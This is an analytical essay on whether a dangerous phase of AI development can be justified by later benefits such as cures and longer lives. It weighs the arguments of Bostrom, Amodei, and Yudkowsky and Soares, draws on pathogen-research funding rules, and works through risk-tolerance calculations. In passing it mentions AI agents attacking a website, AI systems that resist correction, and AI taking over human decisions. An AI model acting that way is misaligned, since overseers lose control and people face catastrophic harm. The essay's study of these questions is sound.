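# Whether a Dangerous Phase of AI Development Can Be Justified by Later Benefits

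## The argument that a dangerous phase of AI must come first

Many of the people who build advanced AI, and some of the philosophers who write about it, expect systems far more capable than today's to cure major diseases, speed up economic growth and help protect humanity from other disasters. They also think that such systems could kill very large numbers of people, possibly everyone, if they arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Some of these people make the transition argument, which holds that a dangerous phase of AI development is worth accepting because the benefits, or a lasting kind of safety, can only come afterwards. The dangerous phase is the period in which AI systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe but nobody can yet show that they are safe.

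The question is practical in 2026 because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, call their own newest models dangerous and, with short interruptions, keep building. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "now the risks are clearly here", and his leading example was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage. The same month, Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, as saying, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

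### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches human performance in nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The boundary between them is vague, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), does not specify it because nothing in the paper depends on exactly where it lies. The distinction matters more when someone claims that the benefits require one or the other. A cure for Alzheimer's disease might need superintelligence, or AGI, or only a good specialised system for biology. The less capable the AI needed for the cure, the weaker the case for building more capable AI.

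Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) uses chess to explain why alignment may become harder as systems improve. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but the reverse is hard, and people who check the work of a system more competent than they are will be in the novice's position.

A pause is a deliberate halt to the training or release of more capable systems, meant to end after a set time or once some condition is met. Proposals differ considerably in what they would delay. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Amodei's "pacing", companies take the time to align and safeguard their models,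 and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so, but training continues, so this is not a pause. A person who favours a pause may therefore accept or reject the transition argument, depending on what they want to stop and when.

### Crossing a minefield and camping in it

Step risk is the danger of moving to a more capable AI system, however long the move takes. A family crossing a minefield faces this kind of risk, because the danger comes from their footsteps. If the path carries a one-in-ten chance of an explosion, it carries that chance whether they cross in ten minutes or in a day. Going slowly may even lower the risk if they use the time to look where they step.

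Now suppose that the family camps in the middle of the field, fetching water and firewood, with a one per cent chance of setting off a mine each day. The chance that they have set one off is a little under 10 per cent after ten days and about even after seventy. This is state risk, danger that accumulates with time spent in a given condition. The family's reason to leave does not weaken as they wait.

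Bostrom appears to have introduced the distinction between state and step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. The entry's example of a state risk is an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029, and it names AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. State risks give people a reason to leave the state soon, but step risks give no general reason to hurry or wait, because the better choice depends on how the danger changes in the meantime.

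Transition arguments usually ask people to accept a step risk in order to escape a state risk, and they depend heavily on which state risk the speaker means. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in 2014 that the state risks of the pre-AI world were low compared with the step risk from AI. The notes add that a person who cares about people now alive has a reason to favour speed, since those people may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. On that view, ordinary ageing and disease count as a very large state risk.

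The dangerous phase can also become permanent if developers learn to build systems that could cause a catastrophe but never learn to make them safe.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the transition argument looks like this:

1. Value: the destination, a world with safe and very capable AI, is far better than the present.
2. Necessity: the world cannot reach that destination, or cannot reach it as safely, without the dangerous phase.
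3. Proportion: the gain outweighs the risk.
4. Temporariness: the phase ends, and the danger then falls.
5. Standing: those who take the risk are entitled to impose it on everyone else.

Conclusion: they may take the world through the dangerous phase.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If the eventual outcome is no great improvement, there is no large benefit to weigh against the danger. Even if the outcome would be wonderful, the dangerous phase may not be necessary to reach it. A patient whom tablets would cure has no reason to undergo major surgery, even though surgery is better than dying. And a benefit that can be reached only through the dangerous phase may still not justify the danger, so proportion needs a separate argument.

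The argument depends heavily on the danger being temporary. A one per cent yearly chance of catastrophe comes to about 5 per cent over five years, which some people might accept for a great enough benefit, but to about 63 per cent over a century. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote of the technology's "adolescence", which, in Semafor's summary, humanity must get through unscathed. The word suggests a phase that ends, but it is not evidence that the danger from AI will pass.

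Someone may lack the standing to impose a risk even when the rest of the argument for taking it holds. A trustee who bets a client's savings on a horse without asking has wronged the client, even if the odds were good and the horse wins. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, given that Amodei's company is, in Karpf's view, winning the race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. One can share all of Amodei's worries about the speed of AI development and still think he is the wrong person to set it.

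The argument is demanding because it needs all five premises to be true. Someone who thought each premise 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would think the whole set only about 33 per cent likely (0.8⁵). The premises are also linked. The total risk depends on how long the phase lasts, so anyone who doubts that the phase will be temporary also has reason to doubt that its risks are proportionate.

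If one of its premises is false, this argument fails, but that doesn't prove AI development should stop, since another argument might support it. A common one is that the dangerous phase will come whatever anyone does. Amodei's January essay described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nobody has to justify an inevitable event, but a company that makes it happen sooner or in a more dangerous form has to justify doing so.

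### Three positions

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years in better health. He offers this in place of the comparison with Russian roulette, where a player who declines to pull the trigger is unharmed. He argues that humanity has no such option, because about 170,000 people already die every day and the choice is between "different risky trajectories". In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately raises the life expectancy of people now alive if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

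Bostrom reaches that figure on a person-affecting view, which in his version counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations to later work. The surgical comparison also implicitly assumes two of the premises. An operation ends, but Bostrom grants in a note that superintelligence may arrive gradually, with no single moment of launch. A patient also ordinarily decides about her own body, but Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, so no single patient's consent would settle the matter.

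In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason for its existence was the need to do safety research on frontier models. It argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It also described a pessimistic scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and very advanced AI must not be developed or deployed. The company said that it should always assume it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not.

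Amodei (2026) gives the latest restatement of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He writes that Anthropic's theory of change remains the same, and he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe that they could not, he says, it would stop. For now, he wants the industry to slow down at "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The case now rests less on what a company can learn from frontier models and more on what it can get its rivals to do. Amodei argues that when a careful company succeeds commercially, it pushes others to copy its safety practices, and that this pressure is strongest when the company leads. He concedes that being in the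 lead also accelerates the field.

The burden of proof seems to have moved between the two statements. In 2023 the company was to assume that safety might be impossible until evidence showed otherwise. In 2026 Amodei starts from the belief that it is possible and promises to stop if that belief changes. He would probably answer that three years of work have supplied some of the evidence. He also rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern them. That is reasonable, but it makes proportion harder to satisfy, because if care can lower the risk, the benefits justify at most the risk that remains after developers have taken that care.

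Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, though they fully accept its first premise. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI, yet they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They consider "now or never" a false choice. In their view, the real choice is between rushing ahead, which kills everyone, and taking the time to do the job properly.

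They also address Bostrom's own concern, the interests of people who are dying today. They reply that delay would cost lives only if superintelligence did not kill the same people. They think the sick would have better odds with ordinary biomedical research, narrowly focused AI and preserving brains until medicine can revive the people they belong to. The last of these is a long shot, since nobody has yet been revived this way, and the comparison depends heavily on how likely one thinks a hurried superintelligence is to be fatal. Their complaint about standing does not depend on that estimate. As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in such danger for a possible cure, or asked the families.

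Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence built eventually, after a very long delay. He accepts some delay whenever it would reduce the danger fast enough. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how likely superintelligence would be to kill humanity if it were built today, how quickly developers would get better at building it safely if they waited, and whether the problems it is meant to solve could be solved without it.

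## What it means for the dangerous phase to be necessary

The transition argument's second premise is that the dangerous phase is necessary. "Necessary" can mean at least four things here, and some of them do much less than others to justify the risk.

### Four claims

- Strict necessity: there is no other way to get the benefits.
- Comparative necessity: other ways exist, but none is about as good and less dangerous.
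- Strategic necessity: given what other companies and governments are doing, this one does best to take part.
- Inevitability: the phase will come whatever anyone does.

Suppose a surgeon tells Bostrom's heart patient that a bypass is necessary. If he means that nothing else could keep her alive, he is wrong if a tablet would give her one more miserable year. She might still be sensible to have the operation, because the tablet is so much worse. A risky step can therefore be justified without being strictly necessary. Few of the hoped-for benefits of AI strictly require AI. Medicine, for example, found cures for centuries without it and would presumably keep finding them.

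The patient needs to know whether another treatment would help her about as much with less risk of killing her. Arguments for building advanced AI often leave out this comparison. Bostrom's figure of 97 per cent, for example, comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all, and an option can easily be better than never launching but worse than some other alternative.

A treatment that will arrive soon also counts as an alternative. As Bostrom notes, a patient might postpone a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, but the disease may kill her while she waits. Suppose the operation kills 10 per cent of patients today, a technique due in six months will kill 2 per cent, and she has a 3 per cent chance of dying in the meantime. Her total risk if she waits is just under 5 per cent (1 − 0.97 × 0.98), so today's operation is not necessary. If her chance of dying while she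 waits is 12 per cent instead, her total risk is nearly 14 per cent, and she should have the operation now.

To illustrate strategic necessity, suppose a careless surgeon will operate on a patient tonight unless a careful one operates first. The careful surgeon then has a reason to operate even if tablets would have cured the patient, but that reason disappears if somebody can stop the careless surgeon. Similarly, every company in an industry could truthfully claim strategic necessity even though the industry as a whole had a safer option and didn't take it.

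Inevitability is the weakest of the four as a justification, because something inevitable can still be bad. If the hospital is going to operate whatever the patient says, she still doesn't know whether the operation will do her good. A forecast does give people a reason to prepare, as a town that expects a flood has reason to raise its banks. But with AI, the people making the forecast are often helping to bring it about. When the head of a frontier developer says that superintelligence is coming regardless, part of the reason is that his company is building it. The claim also weakens the case for any particular company, because if the benefits will arrive whoever builds the technology, no one developer's work is necessary for them.

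That leaves comparative necessity as the claim a justification needs, and nobody can assess it without looking at the alternatives.

### Other routes to the benefits

The dangerous phase may be necessary for some benefits and not for others. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence will cure diseases, restore the old to youthful health, and help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. A route that leads to cures for diseases may be useless for countering new bioweapons.

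For medicine, the obvious alternative is specialised AI built for one kind of scientific problem. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can help a chemist look for a drug, but it cannot write malware or persuade people. Yudkowsky and Soares would use such tools alongside gene therapy and cancer vaccines, which they think researchers have only begun to explore. They compare rushing to superintelligence to jumping off a cliff to escape the discomfort of high altitude, when there are other ways down the mountain.

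The best objection to relying on specialised tools is that much of medical research is unlike predicting the shape of a protein. Researchers have to choose which mechanism of a disease to pursue, read papers from several fields, notice when an experiment failed for a mundane reason and plan the next one. A general system might do all of this. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra hopes that chatbots and AI agents, as well as tools like AlphaFold, will lead to new cures for cancer and Alzheimer's, so her optimism is not evidence that specialised tools would be enough.

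Specialised AI is also dangerous. Bostrom warns that it could spread the ability to make more lethal bioweapons or run vast swarms of autonomous drones. The RAND podcast mentions a 2026 experiment in which AI models designed entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. A tool that is good at designing treatments may well be good at designing pathogens. Developers can deal with much of this danger by controlling who uses the tool, but access controls would do little about a general system that pursued its own goals.

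*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes something in between. Its "Scientist AI" would have general knowledge of the world but no goals, and it would take no actions. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A researcher could ask how likely a compound is to shrink a tumour, then decide whether to test it. If the worst dangers come from systems that pursue goals, and might therefore resist correction, this design would avoid them and keep much of the scientific benefit.

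The 2025 paper set out a research plan, not a working system, so nobody could yet say how well such a system would do against ordinary models. The approach also has a real weakness, because a user could turn a sufficiently good question-answerer into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some goal and carries out the answers. A poorer objection is that companies would rather sell agents, because agents finish the work. That preference doesn't make the safer option unavailable, just as a safer treatment is still available when a hospital earns more from surgery.

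Slower general development would still achieve everything on Bostrom's list, but later. It would change the dangerous phase, not avoid it, so someone could think the phase necessary and today's pace unnecessary. Developers who went more slowly could correct faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones, and they could stop early if a less capable system turned out to be enough. But people would die in the meantime. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to up to 62 million deaths, the maximum applying only if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. Some people also argue that delay would make AI more dangerous when it did arrive.

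The remaining proposal is to make people cleverer. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of "supergeniuses" to help the world through the transition. Such people would probably have recognisably human motives and could not copy themselves. But children conceived this year would not be doing research until about 2050, and roughly 1.5 billion people will die in the meantime if death rates stay as they are. Very clever people might also build dangerous AI sooner. And since the team's job would be to make the transition to superintelligence safer, the proposal is not an alternative to that transition.

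For curing particular diseases, specialised AI combined with ordinary research looks like a serious alternative to superintelligence. For reversing ageing in people who are already old, none of these routes is obviously fast enough. This matters because much longer lives account for most of the benefit in Bostrom's models.

### If medicine extends life first

Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing treatments could delay the best date for launching AGI "considerably", whether they came from less capable AI, from AGI confined to special uses or from medicine without AI. The treatments would not have to exist yet. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. If their death rate fell in proportion, waiting fifty years while safety research continued would expose them to five years of mortality at today's rate and forty-five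 years at a tenth of it, the equivalent of about nine and a half years at today's rate (5 + 4.5).

How long they should wait depends on how much they care about the distant future. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which, as soon as AGI is available but before anyone deploys it, death rates fall to the level he expects from superintelligence, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If future years of life are discounted at 3 per cent annually, so that a year of life fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically. At 1.5 per cent it lengthens further, especially where AI starts out very dangerous. He adds that even people who had stopped dying might want to launch AGI eventually, if life afterwards would be much better.

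The weak point is that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he divides progress in AI safety into stages with different speeds and works through eight scenarios. He does think that systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because most new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. He finds a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is several decades away. A drug designed by a superintelligence would also need testing on people, unless the superintelligence's predictions were so reliable that regulators stopped asking for trials.

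Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent on acceptable risk assumes that people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it (1 − 40/1,400). For a rough calculation, let p be the missing number, the chance that medicine would give the same people 1,400 years without superintelligence. They can then expect 40(1 − p) + 1,400p years without a launch, and the limit falls to 97 per cent multiplied by (1 − p). That is about 78 per cent if p is 20 per cent, and about 49 per cent if p is 50 per cent.

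These limits are still very high, and p would have to be about 90 per cent to bring the limit down to 10. So a moderate chance of a medical breakthrough does not overturn Bostrom's result in the simple choice between now and never. That chance matters more when people can also choose to wait, because they lose little by waiting if they can see a breakthrough coming.

### The rule for enhanced pathogens

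Virologists and their critics have had a similar argument about necessity for more than a decade. Some virologists make influenza viruses more transmissible in the laboratory to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, and an accident with such a virus could start the kind of pandemic they hope to prevent. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), argued that safer work could supply the useful knowledge. Their alternatives included studying single viral proteins, modelling molecules on computers and comparing the genes of existing strains. Defenders of the experiments replied that only tests of a whole virus in a living animal can show whether a set of mutations makes it spread.

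US officials later wrote comparative necessity into their rules for funding this work. The White House's science and technology office (OSTP, 2017) recommended that departments approve such a project only if there were "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods to address the same question" with less risk. The health department (HHS) used the same wording in its own framework. Both documents also set a separate condition that the benefits justify the risks. A project could therefore be rejected because a safer method existed, even if its benefits outweighed its dangers.

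HHS reviewed only four projects under the framework. Two studied how avian influenza viruses spread, one through the air and the other among mammals. The reviewers found that no safer method would answer the same questions as well, and the projects received funding in 2019 after changes to reduce the risk. HHS refused to fund the enhanced-pathogen parts of the other two and gave no reason in its public summary.

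The words "the same question" probably helped the successful applicants. The only sure way to find out whether a particular mutated virus can travel through the air between ferrets is to make the virus, but there are many other ways to try to develop a better vaccine. A draft from NSABB (2022), a board that advises the US government on biosecurity, proposed asking whether there were other "scientifically sound" ways of "obtaining the benefits sought". Under that wording, a scientist could not pass the test just by asking a narrow question.

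*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2017 guidance and a later policy from 2024 in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. Borderline projects go to a new independent review body, along with a full assessment of their risks and benefits. The policy does not require scientists to show that no safer method exists, but the review body will write its own criteria and could bring that requirement back.

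The word "necessary" still appears elsewhere. An official can ask for a faster review of research that is "necessary to facilitate an effective response measure" in a declared emergency, provided its benefits exceed its risks. The policy also begins by calling life sciences research necessary for American "global leadership", which is closer to strategic necessity.

A ban is simpler than the 2017 test because it doesn't require comparing the experiment with anything else. But it may also stop work that has no safer substitute. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that shutting down the categories of research in the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. It is also unclear how absolute the ban is, since a footnote says that possible contributions to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter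 controls, said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in a news report relayed by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

### Applying the rule to a drug-discovery model

The U.S. Government exempted purely computational research from the 2026 ban, even software for designing new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The 2017 rule's wording is still a useful test for AI. If a frontier developer wanted to train a more capable general model and gave faster drug discovery as its reason, it would have to show that no feasible and equally effective method carries less risk.

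A company that can choose the question will pass the test of necessity. For example, it can ask how quickly this particular model discovers drugs, and the only sure way to find out is to train the model. NSABB's version is fairer because it is about the benefit, which is that patients get good drugs sooner. The alternatives then include specialised models, better use of existing general models, and more money for clinical trials.

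The company would have to prove how much its model adds to what existing tools can do. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three to discover and seven to test and approve. Existing tools, properly used, would cut discovery to two years, and the new model would cut it to eighteen months. The company could truthfully say that its model halves discovery time. But existing tools would have saved the first year anyway, so in return for the extra risk, patients gain only six months out of ten years. The gain would be much larger if the model could also shorten the trials, for example by predicting side effects so well that fewer drugs failed, but the company should produce evidence that it can.

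The word "equally" is also a problem because, read literally, it lets the company pass if the safer tools are even slightly slower, though they might carry a hundredth of the risk. NSABB's draft drops the word but may be too strict, because a sound but very slow alternative could block a model that would save far more lives for a small additional risk. A sensible test would compare the new model's extra benefit with its extra risk, both measured against the best alternative.

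The company's best reply is that drugs are only one of the benefits. The same model will write software, teach children and do physics, and no collection of specialised tools could replace all of that. This may well be true, but the company must then count the risks from all of those uses too, and it can no longer rely on the benefit to patients to justify its plan. If drugs really are the reason, a safer plan would be to train the model and give access only to medical researchers. That would remove many of the risks of general release, though not the risks of training.

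## How much risk the later benefits could justify

Weighing an extra benefit against an extra risk requires a common unit. Bostrom uses years of life, which a cure adds and a catastrophe takes away. Economists who have studied the question mostly start with income, and two of them calculate a maximum acceptable risk less than one three-hundredth of his.

### Now or never

Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent applies to a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He gets the 40 years of life without it by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. People could expect the 1,400 years after a successful launch if medicine held their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent in rich countries (1 ÷ 0.0007).

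Let x be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, so it is the better choice when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Solving for x gives a limit of 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, launching gives a person 140 more years of life on average, although she has a nine in ten chance of dying at once.

The general version uses yearly risks of death and allows for life becoming better as well as longer:

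x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. If the risk is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by the risk, so m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ is 1/1,400. The symbols q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If they are equal, they cancel out and the limit is 97 per cent again.

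If ageing turns out to be hard to stop and superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent (1 − 40/60). If the resulting 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 per cent (1 − 40/120).

The x in these formulas is the chance of death, which may differ from the chance of misalignment. Bostrom thinks that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97 per cent. But the formulas also assume that survivors have lives worth living. If a launch could instead condemn people to 1,400 years that were as bad as ordinary life is good, each one per cent chance of that would lower the tolerable chance of death by two percentage points, because people would lose the good years and get the bad ones.

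### What a year of waiting costs

Most people who want to delay superintelligence do not want to delay it forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. The simplest rule comes from a 2021 model by D. Binder, which Bostrom cites. While people wait, safety research raises the chance that a launch will succeed, but some other disaster may strike first. Call the chance of success s and the yearly chance of the other disaster m, the background hazard. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of getting through both the wait and the launch is

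e^(−mt) × s(t)

where the first part is the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of success at a rate s′, but the background hazard removes m × s. It pays to wait while s′ is greater than m × s, and the best time to launch is when

s′/s = m

People should wait to launch until the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is no higher than the background hazard, m. If the risk of launching falls at a constant proportional rate r, this happens when the risk reaches m/(m + r).

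Suppose that launching today carries a 20 per cent risk, and that safety research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, compounding continuously. After one year the risk is about 18.1 per cent, and the chance of success has risen from 80 to 81.9 per cent, a proportional gain of 2.4 per cent. If the background hazard is ordinary mortality of 2.5 per cent a year, people lose about as much by waiting as they gain, and the best delay is zero.

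If only human extinction counts as a disaster, and the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1 per cent, the first year's gain of 2.4 per cent from waiting far outweighs that risk. Waiting remains worthwhile until the risk of launching falls to about 1 per cent, which takes 30 years.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives the wait and the launch | Chance that a person alive today survives both |
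|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 years | 7% | 92% | 72% |
| 30 years | 1% | 96% | 47% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95% | 29% |

The technology, the danger and the speed of safety research are the same in both cases. The answers differ only in which losses from waiting are counted. If a woman dies of a stroke in the twentieth year, the launch comes too late to help her, but her death does not affect humanity's chance of survival. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, including people not yet born, will want to wait 30 years, while someone who cares only about people alive now will want to launch, and they would still disagree if they had better forecasts.

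The same rule explains why a government might launch too early even by its own scientists' estimates of the danger. A government that believed it had a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that superintelligence would protect it, would launch once the risk fell to 9 per cent (0.01/0.11). That is about nine times the risk humanity as a whole should accept, if extinction is what matters.

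Bostrom's own timing model also counts the years that people live while they wait. It gives the best delay as

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and the other symbols are as before. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. In the 20 per cent case the formula gives between three and four months.

The formula gives stranger results when the starting risk is larger. Suppose launching today had an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone. If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the formula implies that people should wait 18 years and then launch, although the risk would still be about 32 per cent. If the risk halves every year, they should wait four and a half years. But if it falls by only half a per cent a year, they should launch immediately, despite the 80 per cent risk, because they would die of other causes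 faster than the launch became safer. Bostrom himself notes that very fast and very slow progress in safety both favour an early launch, and that the longest waits come in between. His preference for a short pause once AGI exists comes from a more elaborate version of the formula, in which safety research speeds up at that point.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing returns

These results assume that a year of life in the year 3000 is worth as much as next year. If future years are instead discounted at 3 per cent annually, Bostrom's medium rate, the 40 years without superintelligence count for about 18, but the 1,400 years count for only about 33, because most of them are far away. The limit in the choice between now and never therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

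Discounting also lengthens the best delay, because it reduces the value of the later benefits more than it reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can shorten the best delay, since an impatient person wants the better life to begin quickly.

A better quality of life after launch favours launching earlier, but only up to a point. With the 3 per cent discount rate and the same 10 per cent yearly progress in safety, people should launch immediately if the risk is below about 26 per cent and life would be twice as good afterwards. The threshold rises to about a third if life would be ten times as good, and never passes 35 per cent even if life would be infinitely good. Once the benefit is that large, increasing it changes little, and people should concentrate on surviving to receive it.

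The last adjustment gives less value to each extra year as a life gets longer. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately, even though their expected number of remaining years is the same either way. He uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times.

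Here is what Bostrom's formulas give for the 20 per cent case as these adjustments accumulate:

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 3 to 4 months |
| Future years discounted at 3 per cent | About 2½ years |
| The same, and life after the launch is twice as good | None |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | Just under a year |

Delays remain generally short under all of these adjustments, which supports Bostrom's claim that his result is robust. But the power of 0.74 comes from people who expect lives of ordinary length. Nobody has experience choosing between one century of life and fourteen, and people might value the later centuries much less than the formula implies.

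### When the benefit is income

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones considers a different trade, between faster growth and extinction. He imagines a society that can run advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year makes people 10 per cent richer but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life in terms of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services. Americans' lives are usually valued at about $10 million each, or roughly $250,000 for each remaining year of a 40-year-old's life. Since average consumption is about $40,000, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Call this ratio v, the yearly growth from AI g and the yearly chance of extinction δ. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

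δ × v < g

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10. It will reach 10 eventually, because as people get richer, they gain less from each extra dollar and have more to lose by dying. How quickly it does so depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit as the last. The ratio v then rises slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years. People become 55 times as rich, and the total chance of extinction is 33 per cent (1 − e^(−0.4)). For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, society should stop after about two and a half years, with a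 2 per cent chance of extinction.

The conclusion changes if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1. Society should then stop when v reaches 5, and v is already 6, so it should never start, whichever of the three values of γ is right. Poorer people might disagree. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half years of consumption and would still want to run the AI.

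The results for γ above 1 are so cautious because consumption can then raise well-being only up to a ceiling. With γ at 2, the average American in Jones's model is already six-sevenths of the way to that ceiling, so even infinite wealth could not justify a one-off extinction risk above about 14 per cent (1 − 6/7).

### A planner who almost always refuses

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares two futures from the standpoint of a benevolent planner choosing on behalf of all humanity. In one, people keep control of the important decisions, and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. In the other, AI takes over those decisions, and growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more. Growiec and Prettner argue that the fastest growth requires a takeover because human decisions would be too slow, but a takeover could lead to extinction, either immediately or years later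 if the AI resists correction.

With γ at 1.5, growth of 30 per cent after the takeover and a 3 per cent discount rate, the planner accepts the takeover only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts only if it is at least 196 years away. If the danger rises without limit as people become richer, the planner never accepts. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic attitudes to risk would refuse in nearly every scenario unless the AI were almost completely safe.

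Growiec and Prettner's result depends partly on γ. They prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals find them, and with γ at 1 the limit would be about 45 per cent. The result also depends on how well off they assume people already are. They measure consumption in multiples of the level below which a person dies, and their limits fit a world in which people now consume about 47,000 times that level. One person could plausibly spend $47,000 in a year, but the multiple would then imply that people can survive on $1 a year.

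People so far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from further growth if γ is above 1. When γ is 1.5, these numbers make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. The table repeats the calculation with six:

| γ | Limit found by Growiec and Prettner | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
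| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So a planner with ordinary risk aversion would refuse almost any risk only if they also valued life extremely highly compared with consumption. Many AI researchers' estimates of the danger would still exceed a limit of 8 or 16 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner point out that a population can make up for individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from extinction, so a planner may have reason to be more careful with humanity's survival than individuals are with their own lives. They also acknowledge that γ in their model describes both how people feel about risk and how they like to spread consumption over time. Nobody knows whether one number can describe both when the risk is extinction.

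### Why longer lives change the answer

As an important exception to his cautious results, Jones finds that people may reasonably accept large risks of extinction if AI also reduces mortality, even when γ is well above 1. The ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit how many years someone can live. In his model with γ at 2, infinite wealth makes each year of life only a sixth better. Doubling everyone's remaining lifespan, with each year as good as before, would double the value of their lives and so justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

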